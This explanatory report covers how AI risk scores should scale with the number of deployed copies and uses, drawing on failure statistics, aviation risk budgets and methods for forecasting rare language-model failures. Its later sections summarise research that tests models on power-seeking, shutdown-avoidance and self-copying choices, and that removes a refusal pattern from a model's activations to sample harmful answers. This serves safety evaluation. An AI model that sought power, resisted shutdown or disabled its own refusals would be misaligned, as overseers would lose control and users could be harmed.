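# Scaling AI Risk Scores with the Number of Deployed Copies, and Whether They Capture Systemic Risk

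## Risk, copies and what is being counted

An AI risk score is a number or level that summarises how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Developers, regulators and others use these scores to rank systems, or to trigger an action such as further testing when a score passes a threshold. The score usually applies to a trained model, which is essentially a large file of numbers. To use the model, an operator loads the file onto suitable hardware and connects it to other software, such as a chat window or a company's email. Each running deployment is called an instance, or copy, and nothing in the file limits how many can run at once.

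Suppose that one pharmacy runs a single copy of a model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and that a few years later a million pharmacies and clinics each run a copy. The model is unchanged and misses dangerous combinations at the same rate per prescription. Its risk score should stay the same if it measures how reliably the model checks a prescription, but should rise a great deal if it measures how much harm to expect over the coming year. Both readings are reasonable, but if an assessor publishes one number without choosing between them, readers can't tell which is meant.

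### Risk as expected loss

The usual mathematical definition of risk concerns expected harm. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposal for monitoring AI systems while they run, start from the wording of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which combines the likelihood of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. They turn this into a sum:

R = Σ L(ω) · p(ω)

Here ω is one possible outcome over a stated period, p(ω) is its probability and L(ω) is the harm it would do. The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and an outcome adds more to the risk if it is more likely or more harmful.

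Suppose a copy of a customer-service model can go wrong in two ways in a given month. It has a 1 in 100 chance of giving advice that costs a customer $200, and a 1 in a million chance of leaking records at a cost of $2 million. Each possibility contributes $2, for an expected loss of $4 a month. The equal weighting is a weakness in the definition, because the leak might bankrupt the operator while the bad advice would barely affect its accounts. An expected value is an average, so it gives little information about the rare, extreme outcomes in the tail of the distribution.

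Both p and L depend on where and how the model runs. A prescription checker does less damage if a pharmacist reads every result than if the result goes straight to a dispensing machine. Banerjee and Raju conclude that risk is not a property of a model considered in isolation, but their method applies this only to a limited extent. It divides R among datasets, hardware and models, and leaves the deployment context as a term that others may add. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing two models with identical files. Their risk profiles differ because one runs in an isolated test environment, while the other interacts with users, calls software tools and feeds into consequential decisions.

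A statement such as "this model has a risk of $4" is therefore incomplete without the deployment and the period it covers. Tests of the model help to estimate some of the probabilities in the sum, but the sum cannot be calculated from them alone.

### Units of scale

A thousandfold increase in deployment could mean more instances, more users or more uses. The number of instances, N, suits faults that affect a whole copy, such as a wrong setting at installation. The number of users shows how many people harm could reach directly, but it counts someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who delegates work all day. The number of uses, n, where a use is one query or task, is closer to the number of opportunities for error, but it gives a spelling check the same weight as a tax return.

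Running time matters once a system acts without waiting for a question. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, are an example. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), each dot is always on, monitors the email and calendars its user has connected, and has its own cloud computer for tasks on the web. It is hard to tell where one use of such an agent ends and the next begins, so hours of operation may be a more natural unit. The connected systems are also worth counting separately, because a faulty agent can do less harm with access to one calendar than with access to a bank account.

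Public figures on the scale of AI use several of these units, which are hard to convert into one another. Mediasat, citing Business Insider, reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT. In June OpenAI was still reporting a monthly number, which also includes people who open the application only once a month. For Google, ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026) reports 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, through the interfaces that give software access to the company's models. That is about four times the rate of the year before. None of these figures is a count of instances. A provider's servers commonly handle many people's requests at the same time, so a billion users need not mean a billion copies, and one programmer with a team of agents may run dozens.

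Even within one product, the apparent size of a problem depends on the unit of counting. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users active in a given week, but in only 0.01% of messages. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, it reports 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Possible psychosis or mania therefore looks seven times rarer when counted by message than by user. These rates measure the state of the users and do not show that the model harmed anyone. The percentages also leave out the absolute number of people. If the 0.07% rate still held at 1.2 billion weekly users, it would amount to about 840,000 people a week.

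### The denominator problem

A rate needs a denominator, the number of people, uses or hours over which an assessor spreads the incidents. The choice can reverse a comparison. Imagine two assistants, A and B, over the same year:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful incidents | 100 | 60 |
| Users | 1 million | 1 million |
| Uses | 100 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per million users | 100 | 60 |
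| Incidents per million uses | 1 | 3 |

B looks safer per user, but A looks three times safer per use because its users give it five times as many tasks. Both rates are valid. A health ministry that wants to know how many of its citizens will come to harm has reason to use the per-user rate, while a person with a single task to delegate should use the per-use rate. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this point in a heading of *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, "The Denominator Defines the Question". They argue that exposure, meaning the opportunity for the event to occur, is part of what an evaluator sets out to measure and should not be treated as a later correction.

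For most AI systems, nobody has a good measure of exposure to divide harm reports by. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers a year in which reports of AI harm double. The systems may be failing more often, but people may also be reporting more, detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled, and nobody can tell which from the reports alone. Santoro treats self-driving cars as the one field where the problem is largely absent, since regulators can divide crashes by miles. That seems a little generous, because miles are not all equivalent. Lin and colleagues accept that miles are far better than raw counts, but point out that the exposure in each mile varies with the type of road, the city and the weather.

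Healthcare is much harder. Santoro describes three possible denominators for the same set of harms:

- every output that a model generates, of which a single hospital stay can involve hundreds, many of them unseen by any clinician;
- every decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation from an AI system;
- every patient encounter in which an AI system is active at all, however trivial its part.

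The rates would differ widely, and so would the responsibility they imply. A rate per output focuses attention on the developer's model, while a rate per decision also brings in the clinician who accepted the advice. Hospital records mostly do not show which decisions AI influenced, so a rate per decision is not yet practical either.

Researchers therefore use substitutes. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that databases of AI incidents cannot measure risk without further data on how widely people use the systems and how often they report incidents. For self-driving cars, they use the autonomous miles that companies report to California. For deepfakes, which are synthetic images, video or audio of real people, they count the "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub have given to eight software projects, halving each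 star's weight every 24 months. Stars reflect interest among people who write or run code, which may not closely follow the number of deepfakes in circulation.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates in how many US conversations about suicide or self-harm a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The paper combines OpenAI's published percentages with estimates of the number of users, and arrives at about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while their share of relevant conversations fell from 60% to 33%. A risk score based on the share would therefore have improved over that year, while one based on the total would have worsened.

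These numbers are rough, and both totals may well be too high. Mengesha and colleagues based the share of bad responses on OpenAI's results for "challenging" conversations, and OpenAI warns that the error rates in its deliberately difficult tests do not represent average traffic. The direction of the two trends is more certain, but after allowing for error in the inputs, the researchers gave their reading (more exposure, less harm per exposure) a probability of only about 59%.

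The numerator can be just as ambiguous. Mengesha and colleagues found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on news reports. They estimated that these entries described 2 separate harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The 2025 estimate is so much higher because two entries concerned whole groups of users or chatbots. The same harm therefore grew by a factor of 1.7, 6 or at least 5,000, depending on what is counted.

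*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, makes a broader comparison and finds that usage is rising substantially faster than incidents. The finding held when the researchers varied their assumptions. This suggests that incidents per unit of use are falling, but the data don't support a specific figure for the decline, because the usage index combines users, tokens and spending, and the incident index counts thwarted misuse and unproven allegations in lawsuits along with actual harms.

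### Why copies are cheap, and why their number does not measure capability

Training a large model is expensive, but the developer pays for it once. Sienicki and Sienicki note that each new human expert needs years of education, whereas an operator who has the model, the supporting software and suitable hardware can start another instance without repeating the training. Each instance still needs computation, memory, energy and maintenance. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that running GPT-5 costs $1 to $10 for a debugging job that takes a software engineer an hour and costs $50 to $100 in pay.

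Hardware still limits how many copies can run. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human workers GPT-5's output of about 19 trillion tokens a day would match. If a person thinks through the equivalent of 240,000 tokens in a working day, the answer is 80 million. Epoch AI also looked at software tasks for which the research organisation METR has human completion times. GPT-5 needs between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a person's day of work on these tasks, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The width of the interval is more instructive than the central estimate, because it shows how much the headcount for the same stock of chips depends on how tokens are converted into human work. Epoch AI also explains that OpenAI could not have filled 7 million jobs, because the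 calculation covers only the tasks that the model could already do.

Sienicki and Sienicki call the number of copies an inadequate measure of effective capability. Useful work often requires local information, tools and permissions, and creating a new copy does not provide these. Even a million copies cannot transfer money if they can only answer questions in a chat window, whereas one with the right credentials can. Copies also share weaknesses, so if a model cannot solve a problem because of a gap in its training, a million instances will probably fail in much the same way. More copies do help when the work divides into separate pieces, or when errors vary between attempts and someone can reliably pick out the right answer. The count therefore has some bearing on what a group of copies can achieve, but it is a poor measure because its effect depends heavily on the task, the permissions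 and the quality of coordination.

### What arithmetic a score allows

Multiplying a risk score by a number of copies is meaningful only if the score is on a ratio scale, one of the types of scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified in 1946. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, as with length, money or a count of incidents, so one value can be twice another. Expected loss in dollars is on a ratio scale. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The difference between 10 °C and 20 °C is the same as that between 20 °C and 30 °C, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. On an ordinal scale, such as low, medium and high, the values have an order but the distances between them have no meaning. Most simple risk levels are ordinal. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 does not give the distances meaning, so averaging the numbers is uninformative, and multiplying level 3 by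 a million copies gives a meaningless result.

Sienicki and Sienicki consider subtracting an index of society's control over AI from an index of AI capability. They observe that rescaling both to the range from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. They also warn that a combined score can hide inadequate protection in one critical place behind improvements elsewhere.

Aggregate harm is the total harm that all copies cause over a stated period, so an assessor who measures harm on a ratio scale can, in principle, add it up. Systemic harm is damage to how a whole system works, such as a market or a power grid, and it can be severe even when the direct harm from each copy looks negligible.

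## How risk grows when copies fail independently

Suppose each of N copies of a model has the same probability p of causing a harmful event in a given year, and a failure in one copy does not change the chance of a failure in another. Both assumptions are simplifications, since failure rates differ between queries and copies of one model share its faults, but they make it possible to calculate the risk from N and p alone. The same calculation works for uses, with n as the number of uses and p as the chance of failure per use.

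### Two quantities

Each copy contributes p to the expected number of failures in a year, so for N copies:

expected failures = Np

For the chance of at least one failure, it is easier to begin with the chance of none. A single copy gets through the year without failing with probability 1 − p. If the copies are independent, these probabilities multiply, and all N copies get through with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one copy fails:

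chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With a failure rate of one in a million per copy per year, the results are:

| Copies (N) | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | nearly 100% |

With a million copies, the expected number of failures is one per year, but about 37% of years would have none, another 37% would have exactly one, and the remaining 26% would have two or more. With a billion copies, the average is a much better guide to any one year, because the number of failures would fall between roughly 940 and 1,060 in 95% of years. An operator could plan for independent failures on that scale much as a car insurer plans for accidents.

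When Np is small, the chance of at least one failure is almost equal to Np. If Np is 0.1, for example, the chance is 9.5%. The chance can never be greater than Np, even if the failures are not independent (Boole's inequality). An assessor who knows p but not how the copies' failures are related can therefore use Np as an upper limit.

### Harm that recurs and harm that can happen only once

Suppose a customer-service model mistakenly refunds $200 each time it fails. At the rate in the table, a million copies would lose $200 a year on average, and a billion would lose $200,000. The expected loss grows linearly with the number of copies, without limit.

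Now suppose that every copy has access to the same trade secret, worth $200 million while it stays secret. The first leak destroys that value, so later leaks do no further damage. The expected loss is $200 million times the chance of at least one leak, or about $200,000 for a thousand copies, $126 million for a million and just under $200 million for a billion. The first thousandfold increase in copies multiplies the expected loss by about 630, but the next multiplies it by only 1.6.

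This levelling off is not very reassuring, because the risk levels off only when a leak is almost certain. The chance of a leak reaches 95% at three million copies and 99% at 4.6 million. At that point another copy adds almost no risk, because some other copy would very probably have leaked the secret anyway. Risk accumulates over time in the same way, so a constant 1% chance of catastrophe per year becomes a 63% chance over a century.

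Some harms could recur but don't, because somebody withdraws the system. Abraham and colleagues contrast self-driving cars with deepfake tools. After a fatal crash in 2018, Uber immediately suspended all its autonomous driving. Nobody could do the same for deepfake software, which users had copied thousands of times on GitHub before any authority could act. The linear formula therefore fits models that anyone can download better than models that run only on their developer's servers, where the harms may end with the first serious failure, provided that someone notices it.

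### A risk budget

The second formula also works in reverse. A developer or regulator can choose an acceptable chance of any failure across all copies, α, and solve for the failure rate that each copy may have:

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N) ≈ α/N

The approximation is good when α is small. To keep the chance of any failure at 1% across a million copies, p must be about one in a hundred million; for a billion copies, it must be about one in a hundred billion. Doubling the number of copies halves the permitted failure rate, so a model that is within the limit at launch can exceed it later just because more people use it.

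The risk budget may need to be split further. If ten different faults could cause the same catastrophe, dividing the budget equally among a million copies and the ten faults limits each fault in each copy to a one-in-a-billion chance per year. If each copy also carries out 1,000 tasks a year, the limit for each fault is one in a trillion per task.

### What clean tests can establish

If a developer runs m tests and the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^m. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher failure rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time, so a developer who sees none can say with 95% confidence that p is no more than about 3/m. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to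 surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can say with 95% confidence only that the death rate is no more than about 3%.

The rule gives a ceiling, which may be far above the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators apply it to side effects that are discovered only after a drug goes on sale. If a trial of 3,000 patients found no cases, the ceiling is one in 1,000, even if the side effect occurs in one patient in a million. According to the article, this can make rare side effects look more common than they are.

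To bring the ceiling down to one in a hundred million, a developer needs 300 million tests without a failure. Each test must cover the period to which p refers. If p is a rate per copy per year, the developer has to observe 300 million copy-years, which is 300 times the first year of the planned million-copy deployment. The ratio is the same for a deployment of any size, because the permitted failure rate falls in proportion as the number of copies rises. A single failure during testing would raise the requirement to about 474 million tests. Simulation can fit a year's work into much less time, but the result becomes less reliable the more the simulated tasks differ from the real ones.

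The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. The research organisation RAND asked whether test-driving could establish that autonomous vehicles are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, and a fleet could show that it matches this rate by driving about 4 million miles without an injury. Deaths are much rarer, at 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's result that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

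The cars would change during that time. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, and every change in the cars' driving environment, may invalidate earlier experience. The problem is at least as serious for AI models whose developers replace them every few months. If developers restart the count with every new version, they may never reach 300 million. To carry old results forward, they have to argue that the update did not introduce a new fault.

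Developers also tend to fix failures as they find them, which the rule of three does not account for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a developer can deal with a type of failure once it has appeared, so the remaining risk comes from types that nobody has seen. Its algorithm draws tasks at random from those expected in deployment and records whether each output contains a new type of failure. After every test, it updates an upper limit on the chance that the next task will produce another new type.

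The developer can check this limit as often as desired and stop testing when it is low enough. An ordinary confidence limit does not allow this, because each extra check gives a lucky run another chance to mislead the tester. How low the limit needs to be depends on the number of later uses. Over a million uses, a limit of one in 10,000 allows an average of up to 100 failures of types that never appeared in testing.

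### The aviation precedent

Civil aviation has worked with a risk budget since the 1960s. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces the calculation to British regulators' work on Concorde. The regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. They therefore limited severe accidents from such hazards to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, or one in 10 million hours.

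Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning failures that would cause multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. They divided the allowance equally among these conditions, which gave each one a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Both the 10% and the 100 were convenient round numbers. The FAA defends the limit mainly by arguing that aircraft designed under it and the other rules in the guidance have had an acceptable safety record.

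The size of the fleet does not appear anywhere in this derivation. It comes in through the verbal definitions that accompany the numbers:

| Term | Where the failure is expected | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | At least once in the life of each aircraft of a type | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ |
| Remote | Several times in the total life of a number of aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ |
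| Extremely remote | A few times in the total life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Extremely improbable | Never in the total life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ or less |

A catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable, meaning that it is not anticipated to occur during the operating life of the whole fleet. In a large fleet, a condition that meets the numerical limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour may not meet that definition. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a condition with exactly that rate has about a 6% chance of occurring. With 10,000 aircraft the chance is 45%, and it would be odd to say that the failure is not anticipated. The FAA also certifies each type of aircraft separately, so the fleet includes only aircraft of one type, and the requirement does not limit the total risk across types. An AI regulator who gave each model its own risk budget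 would also fail to limit total risk, which would rise with the number of models.

No manufacturer could demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by test flights alone, since the rule of three would require 3 billion hours without a failure. Engineers rely on redundancy instead. With narrow exceptions, the FAA does not accept any single failure as extremely improbable, so a catastrophe should normally require several failures together. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. The guidance calls for specific studies of whether the systems are independent. Even then, a calculated rate below 10⁻⁹ is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

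This part of the precedent may be more useful for AI than the number. A trained model does not divide neatly into components with known failure rates, but an operator can still add safeguards so that no single wrong output causes a catastrophe. If a pharmacist independently catches 99% of a prescription checker's dangerous mistakes, the rate of dangerous mistakes reaching patients falls by a factor of 100. Demonstrating that catch rate takes far fewer tests than demonstrating a 100-fold improvement in the model itself.

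### A small rate and a large user base

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that the company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, so the estimate amounts to 1.2 million people a week. Mediasat reports 1.2 billion weekly users, which would raise the figure to 1.8 million if the rate had stayed the same.

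The multiplication also enlarges errors. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. If it wrongly flagged just 0.05% of all users, that would be 400,000 people in October 2025, or a third of the total. Adding the total to OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and emotional reliance would count some people more than once, because the categories overlap. Multiplying it by 52 to get an annual total would also be a mistake, since the same person may be in distress for many weeks.

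Like the psychosis figure, 0.15% is a rate of distress, not of failure. OpenAI does not publish the share of these people whom a response harmed. If that share were one in 1,000, responses would have harmed 1,200 people a week in October 2025 and would harm 1,800 a week now.

OpenAI estimates that new safeguards and an improved model cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines on self-harm by 65%. If the number of relevant conversations then grew by half, in line with the user base, the number of bad responses would still fall to 53% of its earlier level (0.35 × 1.5). Relevant conversations would have to grow almost threefold to return the number to that level.

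### Whether only the rate per use matters

Benefits also grow with use, so some people may conclude that total harm is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose that each use brings an average benefit b and has a probability p of causing a harm of size h. The expected net benefit of n uses is n(b − ph). Increasing n makes this total larger but never changes its sign, so if one use is worthwhile, a billion uses are too. A score based on total harm would still get worse as the product became more popular.

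Abraham and colleagues provide some support for this view. In their data, the number of self-driving incidents was nearly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while the number per million miles drifted down. They attribute the volume of incidents to growth in driving, not to worsening safety. The evidence that safety improved is weak, because a trend of that size in the per-mile rate would appear by chance about 27% of the time.

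The objection is largely right for small harms that a company can easily compensate, such as mistaken refunds. It is weaker when the people at risk are not the people who benefit. A pedestrian gains little from each additional self-driving car on the street but is exposed to all of them. The injury rate per mile may stay constant while the pedestrian's own chance of injury rises as more cars are added.

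Even if every user accepts a risk, the risk to an individual and the risk to society can call for different decisions. Imagine a product that gives each user a one in a million chance of death per year. That chance is the same whether a thousand or a billion other people use the product, and many would accept it. Suppose a $100 million fix would remove the danger. With a thousand users, the fix would cost $100 billion for each death avoided in the first year, which is absurd. With a billion users, it would prevent about 1,000 deaths that year, at $100,000 each. The product may have been worth using in both cases, but with a billion users it is unreasonable to leave the fault in place.

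Irreversible harm is a more basic problem for the objection, because the formula n(b − ph) assumes that people can keep using the product after a failure. Some catastrophes would end all further use and benefit. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing one, a thousand copies would run for an average of 1,000 years before it happened, and a million copies for an average of one year. Both deployments would provide about a million copy-years of benefit on average if nobody intervened, but the smaller one would probably give people centuries to find and fix the fault.

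Delaying deployment could also do harm, particularly if AI helps to prevent other disasters. Weighing one disaster against another requires an estimate of how likely each is over the whole deployment, which depends on the number of uses as well as the rate per use.

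## Predicting rare failures at deployment scale from small tests

Safety tests commonly use hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model may answer billions a day. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 0.3%. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) expect that behaviour nobody saw during development will become prominent in deployment. Because developers can't test billions of queries, researchers have tried to learn more from the queries on which a model did not fail.

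The average failure rate in a small test is a poor basis for predicting rare failures at deployment scale, because a few queries may account for most of the risk. Suppose that one query in a million has a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer, and that every other query has a chance of one in a billion. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly include only the ordinary ones. Even if the tester measured the failure rate of those queries perfectly, they would predict one harmful answer in a billion queries. The true number would be about 501, 500 of them from the thousand dangerous queries.

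### The elicitation probability of a query

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore gives each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. This probability distinguishes a query with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure from one with a 1 in a trillion chance, even though a tester who reads one answer to each would usually see two refusals.

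Small elicitation probabilities seem to be common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small, safety-trained models, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so a test with one answer per request would have missed the difference between the two models.

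Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

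Worst-query risk matters if people can repeat or share a query that works. Aggregate risk matters more when a single failure would be catastrophic, and it can be high even if every query has a low elicitation probability. All three measures depend on the upper tail of the distribution of these probabilities, and a small test contains few queries from that tail.

### Fitting and extending the line

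The forecast begins by converting each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a higher risk. The score is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −2.22 for one in 10,000 and 0.37 for 50%.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that the maximum of many random values tends towards one of three families of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family. They support this choice with an analogy to the way a model's error falls during training, which is suggestive but not a proof. If the assumption holds, the fraction S of queries that score above ψ falls exponentially in the tail, so its logarithm follows a straight line with a negative slope a:

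log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, so:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The paper's last step has a sign error, with log n − b instead of log n + b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), an independent analysis of the method, has the plus sign.

To find a and b, a tester ranks the m test queries by score, estimates S for the i-th highest score as i/(m + 1), and fits a line by least squares to the ten highest scores only. The tester then enters the planned number of queries as n and converts the resulting score back into a probability with p = exp(−e^(−Q)).

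### A worked example

Imagine a test of 999 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and the tenth riskiest has one of one in a million. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the scores of the other eight lie exactly on the line between them. The estimates of S at the two ends are 1/1,000 and 10/1,000, so the slope is:

a = (log 0.001 − log 0.01) / (−2.220 + 2.626) ≈ −5.68

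Substituting either point gives b ≈ −19.52. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51:

Q = −(11.51 − 19.52) / (−5.68) ≈ −1.41

This score corresponds to an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. Other values of n give:

| Queries (n) | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
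| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of the probability by two thirds. The researchers report a power law of this form, with a different factor for each behaviour and model.

The example also confirms the sign of b. With the minus sign, the formula would give 99% for the riskiest of 1,000 queries, but the test found 0.01%. The published forecasts are very unlikely to have come from that formula, so the error is presumably only in the printed text.

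The same line gives the other two measures. Only about one query in 2.4 billion would have an elicitation probability above 50%. Assuming queries outside the riskiest 1% add a negligible amount, the aggregate risk for 100,000 queries would be about 12%, which is seven times the worst-query risk. The riskiest 100 queries would account for about 90% of the aggregate risk.

### How accurate the forecasts were

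Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual worst case. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and their base models.

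In most of these experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. This can be calculated in a single pass without generating any answers, which made it practical to check the forecasts against so many queries. However, it misses every other wording of the same information.

As a baseline, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for −log p. The baseline extrapolates mainly from typical queries, whereas the line uses only the ten riskiest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

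| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The line is clearly better, but a forecast that is typically wrong by a factor of 50 would be little help in deciding whether a model meets a strict limit. The errors also varied widely, and 72% of the line's forecasts came within a factor of ten. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the research, reports 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

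The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Increasing the test data from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the line's average error by 0.68 and the baseline's by only 0.08. For behaviour frequency, the baseline became less accurate with more data.

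The aggregate-risk forecasts used 1,000 test queries to predict risk in deployments of up to 500,000 queries. The researchers had only 100,000 queries per topic, so they drew from these repeatedly to simulate the larger deployments, which slightly understates the true risk. The average error rose only from 1.14 at 10,000 queries to 1.36 at 500,000.

A smaller experiment replaced the fixed sentence with a more realistic measure. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 queries 100 times, or 500 times where failures were very rare, and the researchers counted the answers that contained a key piece of information. Forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no deployment query would be riskier than the riskiest test query. The deployments in this experiment had at most 10,000 queries, so the researchers did not have to extrapolate as far.

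To study misaligned actions, the researchers varied the system prompt, the instructions that adapt a model to a particular product. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for different fields and personalities, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In this experiment, n is the number of differently configured assistants, which is closer to a number of instances than the number of user questions would be.

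The average absolute error for worst-query risk was 0.05 on the 0-to-1 probability scale, against 0.12 for the baseline. When no test prompt had made the model favour the misaligned option, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. For sets of ten questions, the two methods performed about equally well. A choice between two written options may also predict poorly what a model does when it can act freely.

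### Measuring the chance of a harmful answer

Fitting the line requires an elicitation probability for every test query, and estimating these by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. If a query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 500 samples will contain none about 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues reduce the compute needed with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then correct for how much more often that version produces them.

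To build the unsafe version, they find a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals and partly remove it while the model runs. A separate model judges whether each answer is harmful. A harmful answer counts as its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it, and a harmless answer counts as zero. The estimate is the average over all the answers.

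Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and is 2,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of them. Each harmful answer has a weight of 1/2,000, so the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. The weights become unreliable if the unsafe version differs too much from the original. The researchers therefore blend the two models, or switch back to the original after the first few words, and choose the settings using a tenth of the queries.

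The technique's estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The technique requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the judge carry over into the estimate. The experiments covered only single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering.

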